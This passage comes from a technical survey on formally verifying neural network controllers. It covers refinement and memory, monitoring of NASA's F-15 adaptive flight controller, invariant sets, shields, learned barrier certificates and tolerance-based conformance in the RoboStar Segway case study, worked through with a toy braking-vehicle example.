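From four of the six starting distances, the vehicle drives too far on its second move, because the average still counts road it has already covered. A tester who holds the distance constant would miss this, since the average of two equal readings is the reading itself. The coverage test on single distances also misses it, because the policy gives an allowed speed at all six when the readings are steady. The test finds the fault when it is run on pairs of readings, because 9 of the 36 pairs are missing from the competence domain. Driving the smaller of the average and the latest reading repairs the policy.

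Checking the thirty-six pairs and the six first steps is enough here for histories of any length, because the policy remembers only one earlier reading. For a recurrent network, an engineer can look for a set of hidden states with three properties: it contains the starting state, no input leads out of it, and R allows the network's output for every state in it and every input. If such a set exists, the network is safe after every history. The search can fail for a safe network, because the set may have to include hidden states that never occur in practice.

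Too little memory can also make a requirement impossible to meet. Suppose a rule requires driving at exactly the speed shown on a road sign, either one cell or three, and the policy no longer remembers the sign. Each history has an acceptable speed, so every history is in dom(R). But the policy cannot tell a history with one sign from a history with the other, so it must treat them alike, and no single speed is acceptable for both. A policy with limited memory can refine a specification only if the histories it cannot tell apart share an acceptable output.

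A network with memory can adapt to new circumstances even though its weights never change. Lo's *Adaptive vs. Accommodative Neural Networks for Adaptive System Identification* calls recurrent networks that do this "accommodative", as opposed to networks that adjust their weights during use. A product that is said to no longer learn after release may therefore still respond differently to the same input next month.

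### Weights that change in use

We can also treat a policy that keeps learning as a policy with memory, whose memory includes its weights. In practice, though, verification tools treat the weights as constants, so a proof about the old network no longer applies once the weights change.

For example, K(d) = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 4) keeps one cell spare. Replace the fixed margin of one cell with a margin m that the vehicle can learn:

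Kₘ(d) = ReLU(d − m) − ReLU(d − m − 3).

Suppose the vehicle starts with m = 1 and lowers m by 0.1 whenever the driver behind sounds the horn. Kₘ refines v ≤ d as long as m is at least 0, so the policy passes a check after each of the first ten horn blasts. The eleventh lowers m to −0.1, and when no free road is left, the vehicle moves forward by a tenth of a cell per step. The earlier checks could not have revealed this, because the policy was safe until then.

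Preventing the update rule from lowering m below 0 solves the problem. Kₘ then refines R after any sequence of horn blasts, and a single proof covers them all. In the terms used for recurrent networks, the margins from 0 upwards are a set of memory states that no input can make the policy leave. For a network with millions of weights, the safe set has no such simple description. The region of weights that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute has the same purpose, but only for an average score.

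Mili and colleagues drew on refinement calculi for their online learning framework. They applied it to multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary layered feedforward networks, and to radial basis function networks, in which each hidden neuron responds according to the input's distance from that neuron's own centre. Their preliminary results are stronger evidence of interest in refinement for learning systems than of its working for a real controller. In the same year, Sheldon and Mili still held that the function of an adaptive system "cannot be inferred from static analysis".

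### From proof to monitoring

Members of the same group then moved towards monitoring the system while it runs, for reasons given in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (2006) by Liu, Cukic and colleagues. Their 2003 work with Mili, which applied formal methods to certain families of networks, suggested that the data a network learns from significantly affect the system's behaviour. Abrupt changes in the environment are likely to produce learning behaviour that nobody has seen before, and nobody can list every possible environment in advance. They therefore concluded that continual monitoring was the most promising approach. In refinement terms, they could not write down the set of learning histories that a proof would have to cover.

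The test case was NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System for the F-15, which is designed to keep a damaged aircraft under control. One network, trained before the flight, predicts how the aircraft should respond. Another program estimates from live data how it actually responds. If an aileron breaks, the prediction and the estimate differ, and a second network learns the difference during the flight so that the controller can allow for it.

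In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues placed monitors around this second network. A novelty detector learns the region that data from normal flight occupies. In its simplest form, it finds the smallest sphere that contains the data and flags any point outside it. A mathematical transformation lets the boundary follow more complicated shapes.

Other monitors track the learning itself, using an idea from stability theory called a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the state where the system should settle, is positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, a system that starts near the settling point stays near it. Liu and colleagues built four similar functions that compare distances inside the network with distances in the data it is learning. A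 high value means the network does not yet represent its data well.

They trained the novelty detector on 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, then simulated two failures, each in a run of about ten seconds and 200 data points. In one run, the left stabilator, a control surface on the tail, jammed at 3 degrees. In the other, the aircraft lost half the surface of its right aileron. Both failures occurred at the 100th point, and the detector gave its highest readings after that point. The aileron data lay further outside the normal region than the stabilator data, as expected from the more serious damage.

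The learning monitors also spiked at the 100th point. After the stabilator jammed, they returned close to zero within about 50 points (2.5 seconds at 20 points a second). They took longer after the aileron damage. Liu and colleagues warn that confidence in the network's output "diminishes drastically" during such a period, which is when a damaged aircraft most depends on its controller.

A return to zero shows that the network has settled on its data, but not that the resulting commands are safe. The vehicle that learned from the horn would look stable at m = −0.1 if the driver behind fell silent. The novelty detector likewise checks whether an input resembles earlier ones, which helps establish whether old evidence still applies but doesn't test the output. The part of the design closest to refinement is a safety monitor that stops unsafe adjustments from reaching the controller, since it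 compares outputs with a rule. Liu and colleagues point out that the monitor requires extensive knowledge of the aircraft. Their published evidence covers two simulated failures and one of the system's five networks.

Later work by the group filled some gaps. The 2006 paper uses the degree and duration of a novelty to separate brief disturbances from real failures. It also reports that the stability monitors do not suit networks that learn from stored batches of data, because the monitors react to rapid changes from one data point to the next. For these networks, it attaches a confidence value, the validity index, to each output. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reports that this index flags regions where the network has seen little data or has learned badly. Liu also reduced the computation needed to train the novelty detector on n points from the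 order of n³ to n^(3/2) log n, which made it fast enough to use in flight. *Run-time assessment of neural network control systems* combines the monitors into one risk estimate and proposes traffic-light signals to warn the pilot.

### Approval before use

Monitoring fits badly with how aviation authorities approve software. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that safety assurance is based on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. Adaptive systems had by then worked well in industrial plants and missile guidance, but civil aviation had not used them. Wilkinson and colleagues found it extremely difficult to say how the existing software standard, DO-178C, applies to adaptive systems in general. They could do so for a specific system, and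 went through the standard's objectives one by one for an example controller. They also recommend addressing adaptation from the start, in the requirements for the whole system, because some of the necessary objectives concern more than the software.

Regulators and researchers have mostly started with networks that stop learning. NASA slides from 2021 describe the first European aviation guidelines on machine learning as aimed at offline supervised learning. Flinkow's *Formal Verification of Continuous-Learning Cyber-Physical Systems* observes that most verification methods also assume that a model stops learning once it is in service. Flinkow proposes studying differentiable logics, which turn a logical requirement into an extra penalty during training, and making them expressive enough for requirements about probability and time. Like the penalty against negative flips, this one cannot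 rule out violations, so the network still needs a check after each update.

That check is more practical when the weights change less often. A manufacturer that retrains a fleet's braking network overnight has hours to verify the new version and can keep the old one if the proof fails. The F-15 network could learn from a new data point in every control cycle. At the simulator's rate of 20 cycles a second, a verifier would have 50 milliseconds to check each new version before it took effect.

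## From safety over time to a rule for each decision

The braking rule v ≤ d has been enough so far because the example vehicle can stop instantly. Real vehicles take time to slow down. Suppose the speed can change by at most 1 per time step, and let u be the speed in the previous step. The top speed is still 3, but the road may now be longer than five cells.

The policy min(d, 3) satisfies v ≤ d at every distance but can still cause a collision. With five free cells and u = 3, the vehicle drives three cells and then two, which leaves none. The policy then commands a speed of 0, but the vehicle can only slow from 2 to 1, so it hits the obstacle.

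Marzari and colleagues distinguish step-wise verification, which checks one decision at a time, from multi-step verification, which checks the closed loop of policy and environment. Step-wise tools are more mature. But a policy's actions determine its later inputs, so a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe over a long run. Mitsch likewise argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that guarantees about autonomous systems are not properties of a neural network in isolation.

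We can still check one decision at a time if we choose a rule strict enough that a policy which obeys it at every decision stays safe for the whole run.

### Requirements on whole runs

A run is the sequence of states and actions that a closed loop produces, and a requirement on runs is a set of acceptable runs. A safety property requires that something never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a specific step, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the event might still come later.

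Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building. It must never enter the conference room while the room is occupied, which is a safety property. It must also visit the break room at least once and keep returning to both offices, which are liveness properties. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the robot must reach the break room within 100 steps and hasn't reached it by step 100, it has permanently violated the requirement.

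A closed loop refines a requirement on runs when every run it can produce is acceptable. Process-algebra models of controllers use a similar inclusion, with sequences of events as runs. Inclusion is transitive, but it does not require the system to do anything useful. A parked vehicle satisfies any requirement that only forbids collisions, so we have to add a liveness property to exclude it, such as eventually reaching the obstacle. A system with no runs refines every requirement, just as the relation "false" does in Hoare and He's theory.

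### The states from which the vehicle can still stop

If the vehicle drives v cells in this step, it must drive at least v − 1 in the next, then v − 2, and so on down to 1. Choosing v therefore commits it to at least v(v + 1)/2 cells of road, and the choice is safe only if

v(v + 1)/2 ≤ d.

A speed of 1 needs one free cell, a speed of 2 needs three, and a speed of 3 needs six. The input to the policy is now the pair (d, u), and the rule becomes the relation

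R∞ = {((d, u), v) : |v − u| ≤ 1 and v(v + 1)/2 ≤ d}.

The slowest speed available is u − 1, or 0 if the vehicle is already at rest. R∞ therefore allows at least one speed exactly when u(u − 1)/2 ≤ d. Let I = dom(R∞) be the set of states that meet this condition.

Suppose the vehicle is in a state in I and the policy chooses a speed v that R∞ allows. Since v is a whole number, v ≤ v(v + 1)/2 ≤ d, so there is no collision in this step. The new state is (d − v, v), which is in I if v(v − 1)/2 ≤ d − v. Adding v to both sides gives v(v + 1)/2 ≤ d, which holds because R∞ allows v. The new state is therefore in I, and the same argument applies to every later step.

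An invariant set is one that the system never leaves once inside, like the safe set of hidden states in a recurrent network. For a safety proof, *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) also requires the set to contain every starting state and no unsafe state. Given the argument above, we only need to check that the set contains every starting state.

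| Free cells d | Previous speed u | Slowest next speed | Road needed to stop | In I? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |

At distance 3 and speed 3, the vehicle can drive two cells, then one, and come to rest against the obstacle. At distance 2 and speed 3, it can drive two cells without breaking v ≤ d, but in the next step it has to move at least one more cell, and none is free. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes the same situation with a car heading for a wall at high speed, where a collision can be predictable well before it happens.

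Four states are missing from the domain of R∞: speed 3 with zero, one or two free cells, and speed 2 with none. Refinement does not constrain the policy in those states, so a proof of safety needs to show both that the policy refines R∞ and that every starting state lies in dom(R∞). Changing the network cannot establish the second part, because a vehicle released at speed 3 two cells from an obstacle will crash under any policy.

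R∞ is also as permissive as a safe rule can be. If a policy chooses a reachable speed that R∞ forbids, the next state is outside I, where even the hardest braking can't stop the vehicle in the remaining road. A policy is therefore safe from every state in I only if it refines R∞. If the vehicle always starts at rest, the policy has to obey R∞ only in the states the vehicle reaches. Smaller invariant sets give stricter rules. For example, a vehicle that never exceeds a speed of 1 can always stop, but a rule that enforced this limit would reject much safe driving.

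The single-neuron network ReLU(u − 1) refines R∞ by braking until the vehicle stops. To make the vehicle reach the obstacle, we can add the rule that v ≥ 1 whenever d ≥ 1. The two rules are consistent, because R∞ allows a speed of at least 1 in every state of I with a free cell. Under both rules d falls by at least 1 per step, so the vehicle arrives within d steps. According to Mitsch, a liveness proof needs either a finite plan or a function that measures progress towards the goal. Here that function is the remaining distance, so we can express liveness, like safety, as a rule for each decision.

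### Control envelopes and shields

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies this idea to systems that move continuously between decisions. The method starts from a control envelope, a controller that leaves some choices open. In the paper's cruise-control example, the envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only under stated conditions. A person proves in a theorem prover that the envelope avoids collisions forever. Software then derives a formula for the state-action pairs that the envelope allows.

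If a network's action satisfies this formula in every state of the invariant set, the network refines the envelope and the guarantee also holds for the network. The formula concerns single decisions, so checking it doesn't require simulating the network over time. One of the conditions in the cruise-control example is p ≥ v²/2B, where p is the distance to the car in front, v the closing speed and B the strongest braking. This is the continuous counterpart of u(u − 1)/2 ≤ d.

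The alternative is to follow the network and its surroundings forward in time. Methods that do this have to approximate the reachable states, and the approximations get looser at each step. Mitsch reports that in practice these methods give guarantees for seconds at most, which is too short to cover a flight of several hours.

Teuber and colleagues tested their method on published networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 hidden neurons, and each previous piece of advice is a separate case. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level and left out the advice that no conflict exists. They proved two of the eight cases safe, those following "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more.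 The network then advises a descent at that rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

A shield enforces such a relation while the system runs. Zhu and colleagues build one around a network that balances a pendulum, which starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90. They search for a much simpler controller that imitates the network, and find one that adds −12.05 times the angle to −5.87 times the angular velocity. They then prove that this controller keeps the pendulum inside an invariant set. The shield allows any network action that leads to a state in this set and replaces any other action with the simple controller's.

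If the system starts inside the set, the shielded policy refines the relation whatever the network's weights are. In the experiments, shielding typically added a few percent to the running time, and on the pendulum the shield never intervened.

Frequent intervention can make a system lose liveness. Suppose we put a shield based on R∞ around the network min(d, 3), with braking by 1 as the fallback. From five free cells and speed 3, the network's command of 3 would need six cells, so the shield replaces it with 2. With three cells left, it replaces another 3 with 1, and with two cells left, it replaces 2 with 0. The vehicle is now at rest, and it stays there forever because the network still outputs 2 and R∞ still forbids it.

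### Finding the reachable states of one policy

An envelope requires someone to know a suitable invariant set in advance, but in puzzles and planning problems perhaps no one does. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann compute one from the policy in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

Their method groups states by whether they satisfy simple conditions, such as x ≤ 7. It draws an arrow from one group to another if a single decision by the policy can move the system from some state in the first to some state in the second. The solver therefore never has to handle several copies of the network at once. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe, and the reachable groups form an invariant set for that policy.

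Because a group can contain many states, a path of arrows may not correspond to any real run. When it doesn't, the method applies abstraction refinement, adding questions that split the groups, and tries again. Vinzent and colleagues had to handle a new kind of false alarm, in which the environment permits the next step but the policy chooses a different action.

They tested 27 trained policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, on block stacking, sliding-tile puzzles and a transport task. In block stacking, for example, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. With a 12-hour limit per policy, the method proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. The proofs took from 8.6 seconds to almost 12 hours. A general-purpose model checker, running several algorithms, also found the 6 unsafe policies but proved none safe.

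All seven undecided policies had 32 or 64 neurons per layer. Each result also applies to only one policy and one set of starting states, so retraining the network means repeating the whole computation. The invariant set R∞ depends only on how the vehicle moves, so it remains valid for a new braking network, and only the refinement check has to be repeated.

### Learned safety certificates

Control engineers often describe an invariant set by a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state. B must be at least 0 in every starting state and below 0 in every unsafe state, and no step may take the system from a state where B is at least 0 to one where it is negative. The states with B ≥ 0 then form an invariant set. For the braking example,

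B(d, u) = d − u(u − 1)/2

is a barrier function for any policy that refines R∞ and starts in its domain. After the vehicle drives v cells, the new value of B is d − v(v + 1)/2, so R∞ allows exactly those reachable speeds that keep B from becoming negative.

For more complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as B, usually together with the policy. Training penalises violations of the three conditions at sampled states. The trained network is only a candidate for B, because the conditions may fail at states that were not sampled.

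Yu and colleagues try to repair such candidates when they can run the system but don't know its equations of motion. They monitor the policy and the candidate certificate, collect the states where either fails, and retrain on those states. Their main test is a delivery drone that has to avoid 1,024 others.

| Drone policy | Time outside the unsafe set (%) | Time that B's condition on change held (%) |
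|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99 | 45.38 |
| Retrained on safety violations only | 96.61 | not applicable |
| Retrained on safety and certificate violations | 99.13 | 90.66 |

The certificate made the retraining more effective, even though it was initially wrong much of the time. Its conditions can fail before anything bad happens, so the monitor also collects states that lead towards a collision. However, 99.13% is a share of time, and the remaining 0.87% would be about one second of a two-minute flight. The repaired B still violates its condition more than 9% of the time, so it does not prove safety. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee and could in principle make a policy worse, although they never saw this happen.

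*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) assumes a known model and checks the certificate while the system runs. At each step, a monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time. It checks the certificate only within that region, which avoids verifying parts of the state space that the system will never visit.

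The test case is one satellite approaching another, with a control decision every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates correct, in 50 and 253 seconds. It refuted a 16-layer certificate and ran out of time after two hours on an eight-layer one. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every certificate. For the 16-layer certificate, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a four-second lookahead, and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead.

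A short lookahead therefore missed most of the faults that a longer one found. A warning is useful only if it comes while a safe action is still available. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may act too late if the system is already near the edge of the invariant set.

### Refining the requirement to make it learnable

A requirement on runs can be correct and still give a learning algorithm too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) introduces AutoSpec, which rewrites such requirements automatically. AutoSpec works on requirements that combine tasks of the form "reach this region while staying inside that one". The new requirement refines the old one if every run that satisfies the new one also satisfies the old one.

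When a policy performs a task badly, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries four changes in turn:

- It shrinks the target to the part that successful runs reached, and removes areas where runs failed from the permitted region.
- It adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs.
- It narrows the region where the task begins to the side from which runs succeeded.
- It adds a detour through another region that already appears in the requirement.

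In one test, the target region included a room the agent could not escape. The first change removed that room, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In a larger environment with 100 rooms, the success rate rose from almost 0 to about 60%.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all four changes produce refinements. The proof is about the requirements and doesn't show that a policy satisfies them. A policy that satisfies the new requirement in 60% of runs also satisfies the old one in those runs, but in the other runs it may break either requirement, including the parts about safety.

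Their definition has no condition on domains, which matters most for the third change. If an earlier task leads into the region being narrowed, its policy can learn to end in the part that is kept, but there is no earlier task if the whole run begins in that region. In a test where some starting states could not lead to the goal, narrowing raised the success rate from 40% to 80%. Some of such a gain can come from leaving out the hardest starting states. As with any narrowed domain, something else then has to keep the system out of the excluded states.

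AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. A second learning algorithm spread its exploration over all the tasks at once and never succeeded at several tasks in the 100-room environment, so AutoSpec could not refine them. No procedure can find a workable refinement in every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

### When the model is wrong

Envelopes, shields and invariant sets all depend on a model of what happens after each action. R∞ is based on a model in which the obstacle stands still and braking always reduces the speed by 1. Suppose the vehicle is at distance 3 and speed 3 on a wet road. The policy correctly commands a speed of 2, but the wheels slip and the vehicle moves three cells. It is now touching the obstacle at speed 3 and is certain to crash, even though the proof that the policy refines R∞ contains no error.

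The published results have similar limits. In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example, the front car drives at constant speed, so the proof does not cover cases where it brakes. Their two safe verdicts for aircraft depend on the other plane flying level. When they dropped that assumption, they found counterexamples even in those two cases. Marzari and colleagues report that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and list model errors among the open problems.

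Making the model more pessimistic does not always help. Suppose the obstacle might move one cell closer at every step and the vehicle cannot reverse. A collision is then possible from every state, whatever the vehicle does. The largest invariant set is empty, so the resulting rule has an empty domain, and every policy refines it. A model has to include what really happens but still leave the policy some way to stay safe.

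When the environment changes, the invariant set needs a new proof. Zhu and colleagues tighten the pendulum's limit from 90 to 30 degrees, as for a Segway. They keep the original network and search for a new simple controller and a new invariant set. In their experience, this is much easier than training a new network.

Monitoring can detect some errors in the model. Mitsch describes monitors, derived from the formal model, that check whether the real system still behaves as the proof assumes and switch to a fallback if it does not. How much this helps depends on how much room the vehicle has left. If the wheels slip at distance 6 and speed 3, the vehicle ends up at distance 3 and speed 3, and can still stop if the brakes work from then on. If the same slip happens at distance 3, the monitor detects it just as quickly, but by then the vehicle has no safe action left.

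## Refinement with a tolerance for numerical error

The safety rules so far leave the policy some choice of speed. An engineer replacing a conventional controller with a neural network may have no such rule, only the controller's formula, which gives exactly one output for each input. A network refines that formula only if it reproduces every output exactly, which a trained network almost never does.

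In *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025) call refinement on its own "inadequate" for neural networks because their outputs can contain errors. The researchers, from the RoboStar group at the University of York, which models robot software in a diagram language called RoboChart, instead use conformance with a tolerance ε. A policy P conforms to a specification Q with tolerance ε when P refines a widened version of Q, in which the values sent on chosen output channels may vary by up to ε. Everything else must match exactly, including the order of inputs and outputs.

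For a specification that is a set of input-output pairs, the widened version is

Q⁺ = {(x, y) : Q allows some z for x with |y − z| ≤ ε}.

If Q is the controller v = d and ε is 0.085, then Q⁺ allows any speed from 1.915 to 2.085 when two cells are free. When ε is 0, conformance is the same as refinement.

### A network as a set of communicating processes

RoboChart describes each part of a robot's software as a process that exchanges messages with other processes. Attala and colleagues describe a neural network in the same way, so they can reason about it together with the surrounding software.

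Each neuron is a process that receives values from the previous layer, applies its weights in one step, does the rest of its calculation in another and sends the result to the next layer. The neurons in a layer run in parallel, and so do the layers. The model hides the messages between layers, so the rest of the software has access only to the network's inputs and outputs. Another process scales the inputs to the range used in training, scales the outputs back and then waits for new inputs.

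Neurons that run in parallel can finish in many different orders. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2023) shows that the order does not affect the outputs in its model. A simpler model that computes one neuron at a time can therefore replace the parallel one.

The controller that serves as the specification must read all its inputs, then produce all its outputs, and start again with no memory of the previous cycle. The network behaves in the same way, so the two can differ only in the values they output. To prove conformance, it is enough to show that

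|N(x) − y| ≤ ε

for every input x, every output y that the controller allows for x, and each of the network's outputs. If the controller allows several outputs, this condition is stricter than the definition, because N(x) must be close to all of them and not just to one. For a controller that is a function, the two are equivalent.

### How Isabelle and Marabou share the proof

Attala and colleagues use Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the error bound implies conformance for any network and controller of the required form. They use Marabou, a solver for neural networks, for the part of the argument that depends on a particular network's weights. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) lists Marabou's three possible results: a guarantee that the property holds, an input that violates it, or no conclusion.

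To use Marabou, the engineer divides the range of each input into intervals. Choosing one interval for each input gives a box, and the boxes together cover all possible inputs. The method requires every input to be bounded and the controller's function F to be monotone, meaning that F never decreases when an input increases. Within a box, F then lies between its value at the lowest corner, F(lo), and its value at the highest corner, F(hi). For each box, the engineer asks Marabou for an input x with

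N(x) ≥ F(lo) + ε + δ or N(x) ≤ F(hi) − ε − δ.

If no box contains such an input, the network conforms. The small number δ is needed because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so the engineer cannot search for errors "greater than ε". The queries therefore prove a tolerance of ε + δ rather than ε.

Comparing the network with the corners of a box makes the test harder to pass. Even a perfect copy of F fails if F rises by ε + δ or more across a box, so a smaller tolerance requires smaller boxes.

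The 2023 version of the test used the opposite corners, looking for outputs of at least F(hi) + ε or at most F(lo) − ε, which lets some excessive errors through. For example, if F(d) = d on the interval from 0.5 to 0.51 and ε = 0.085, an output of 0.594 at d = 0.5 has an error of 0.094. The 2025 version rejects this output, but the 2023 version accepts it because it is below F(hi) + ε = 0.595.

### The Segway case

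The York group's example is a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep itself balanced. Its software has three conventional controllers, for angle, speed and rotation, and adds or subtracts their outputs to set the speed of each motor. The network replaces the angle controller, which computes

P × (tilt) + D × (gyroscope reading),

where P and D are constants.

The network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, a doctoral thesis, gives its weights:

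h = ReLU(1.22838x₁ + 0.132874x₂ + 0.125424),

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(0.744636h − 0.107753).

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1 after scaling, so the sum inside the first ReLU is always positive and that ReLU changes nothing. Multiplying out gives approximately

N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 0.915x₁ + 0.099x₂ − 0.014).

The network is thus a linear formula, cut off at zero near the origin, that imitates another linear formula.

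In the 2025 paper, Attala and colleagues verified the network with 100 intervals per input, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.085. Outputs are on a scale from 0 to 1, so the network's output can differ from the controller's by up to 8.5% of the range. Covering every combination of the two inputs takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 boxes. Attala mentions that one network could replace all three controllers, which have five inputs between them. That network would need ten billion boxes at the same resolution.

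If the controller is linear, a solver can check the tolerance without the boxes. Since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), an engineer can add the controller's formula to the network as a few extra neurons, so that the enlarged network outputs N − F. The solver can then check whether this difference ever exceeds ε. The boxes are useful for controllers that are monotone but not linear.

The group also wanted to carry over a result about the whole program. With the original controller, they had proved that if P is non-zero, the other controller constants are zero and the tilt is within its permitted range, the software sets both motor speeds to P times the tilt. If the network conforms, the result still holds with the network in place, except that the speeds may be off by up to the tolerance. The error does not grow before it reaches the motors because the software only adds the angle output to the other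 two. If networks with the same tolerance replaced all three controllers, the errors could total as much as 0.255 on the same scale.

This result concerns how the software calculates motor speeds and does not establish that the Segway stays upright. An error in one command changes the tilt at which the next command starts, so the network and the controller can steer the Segway along different paths. In 2023, Attala and colleagues drew this distinction between their work and that of Dupont and colleagues, whose approximate refinement applies to the paths of continuous systems.

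Much of the method was unfinished in 2025. Software could generate the process model from the diagram, which the group had done by hand in 2023, but the automatic translation into the logic used for the Isabelle proofs was still in progress. People still carried out some steps between tools. Marabou can issue a certificate for each guarantee, and the group planned to have Isabelle check these certificates later.

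*Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2024) listed more case studies as future work. As of October 2026, RoboStar's *Publications* page shows no paper on neural network conformance after the 2025 one. The group has continued its Isabelle work on robot software without neural networks, including a 2026 method for proving that a program cannot deadlock. The evidence that conformance is a practical method therefore still comes from one network with two neurons.

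### Why closeness to a safe controller is not enough

In the braking example, let d be any real number from 0 to 3. The controller v = d satisfies the rule v ≤ d with no margin. The network ReLU(d) + 0.085 conforms to this controller with ε = 0.085, but it breaks the rule at every distance. At d = 0, where no road is free, it still moves the vehicle forward by 0.085 cells per step.

A policy can also be safe without conforming. A vehicle that never moves satisfies v ≤ d, but its speed differs from the controller's by up to 3. Conformance treats driving too slowly and too fast as equally bad, whereas the safety rule forbids only driving too fast.

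Now use v = d − 0.1 as the reference controller, and suppose that the vehicle stands still whenever the command is negative. A network within 0.085 of this reference commands at most d − 0.015, so it always satisfies the rule. It matters that the reference can be negative, as the last row of this table shows:

| Reference controller | Highest conforming command at d = 0 | Highest conforming command at d = 2 | Is every conforming network safe? |
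|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.085 | 2.085 | No, one can fail at any distance |
| d − 0.1 | −0.015 (stands still) | 1.985 | Yes |
| max(d − 0.1, 0) | 0.085 | 1.985 | No, one can fail when d is below 0.085 |

Cutting the reference off at zero removes the margin where the road is blocked, although it seems harmless because a vehicle cannot drive a negative distance. The lack of margin there is also why the policy K(d) failed when the engineer used a uniform bound on its rounding error.

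P conforms to Q with tolerance ε if and only if P refines Q⁺. If Q⁺ refines the safety requirement R, then P refines R by transitivity, so every conforming policy is safe.

The converse also holds. If Q⁺ does not refine R, then for some input in dom(R), either Q⁺ allows an output that R forbids, or Q⁺ has no output. In the first case, a conforming policy can choose the forbidden output. In the second, conformance does not constrain the policy on that input. Conformance therefore guarantees safety exactly when the widened reference refines the safety requirement.

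For a reference function q and a safety limit of the form v ≤ L(x), this condition becomes

q(x) + ε ≤ L(x) for every x in dom(R).

An engineer could instead subtract ε from the limit first and check the reference against the tighter rule. This works only if the tighter rule still allows at least one output for every input in dom(R). If R sets both a lower and an upper limit, and they are less than 2ε apart at some input, the tighter rule allows no output there. That input then drops out of the domain, as d = 0 did in R₂.

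The condition also works for whole runs if R is a rule for each decision, such as a control envelope, that keeps the system in an invariant set. Errors then don't accumulate across decisions, because the rule applies to the vehicle's actual state, not the state the reference controller would have reached.

Applying this to the Segway would require a limit on how far the motor command can deviate before the vehicle falls over. In 2023, Attala and colleagues wrote that engineers should choose ε according to the needs of the system. The 0.085 in their 2025 paper is an error value they obtained by checking the network. It measures how closely this network imitates the controller, but someone still has to show that this is close enough.

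### Tolerances add up along a chain

Refinement is transitive, but Attala points out that conformance with a fixed tolerance is not. For example, with ε = 0.085, d + 0.17 conforms to d + 0.085, and d + 0.085 conforms to d, but d + 0.17 does not conform to d because they differ by twice the tolerance. Attala concludes that the relation cannot be used to compare one network with another.

We can chain conformance by adding the tolerances. Suppose P conforms to Q with tolerance ε₁ and Q conforms to S with tolerance ε₂. For any input in dom(S), each output of P is within ε₁ of some output that Q allows, which is within ε₂ of some output that S allows. P therefore conforms to S with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂. The 2023 paper proves the case ε₂ = 0, where Q refines S exactly and P conforms to S with tolerance ε₁.

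This matters when a manufacturer updates a network. Suppose the reference is v = d − 0.1 and the first network is within 0.085 of it. If the manufacturer checks the second network only against the first, with the same tolerance, the second may be as much as 0.17 away from the reference and drive 0.07 cells too far. Checking every new version against the original reference avoids this.

Tolerances add up this way only if the rest of the software doesn't magnify the error. A component that doubles the command also doubles the error, and one that compares the command with a threshold can magnify it more. Suppose a component cuts the motors whenever the command exceeds 2. If the reference commands 1.95 and the network commands 2.03, the vehicle moves under the reference and stops under the network, although the commands differ by only 0.08. Attala notes that conformance does not always carry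 over from a component to the whole system. The Segway software avoids this threshold problem because it decides whether to stop the motors based on the measured tilt, not the angle controller's output.

### Was refinement inadequate, or only the specification?

Conformance is defined as plain refinement of a widened specification, so refinement can handle a network with errors if the specification allows them. Using an exact controller as the specification failed, although it worked in a simplified test in 2023. In that test, which used coarse numbers in place of real numbers, the York group found that the network and the controller refined each other.

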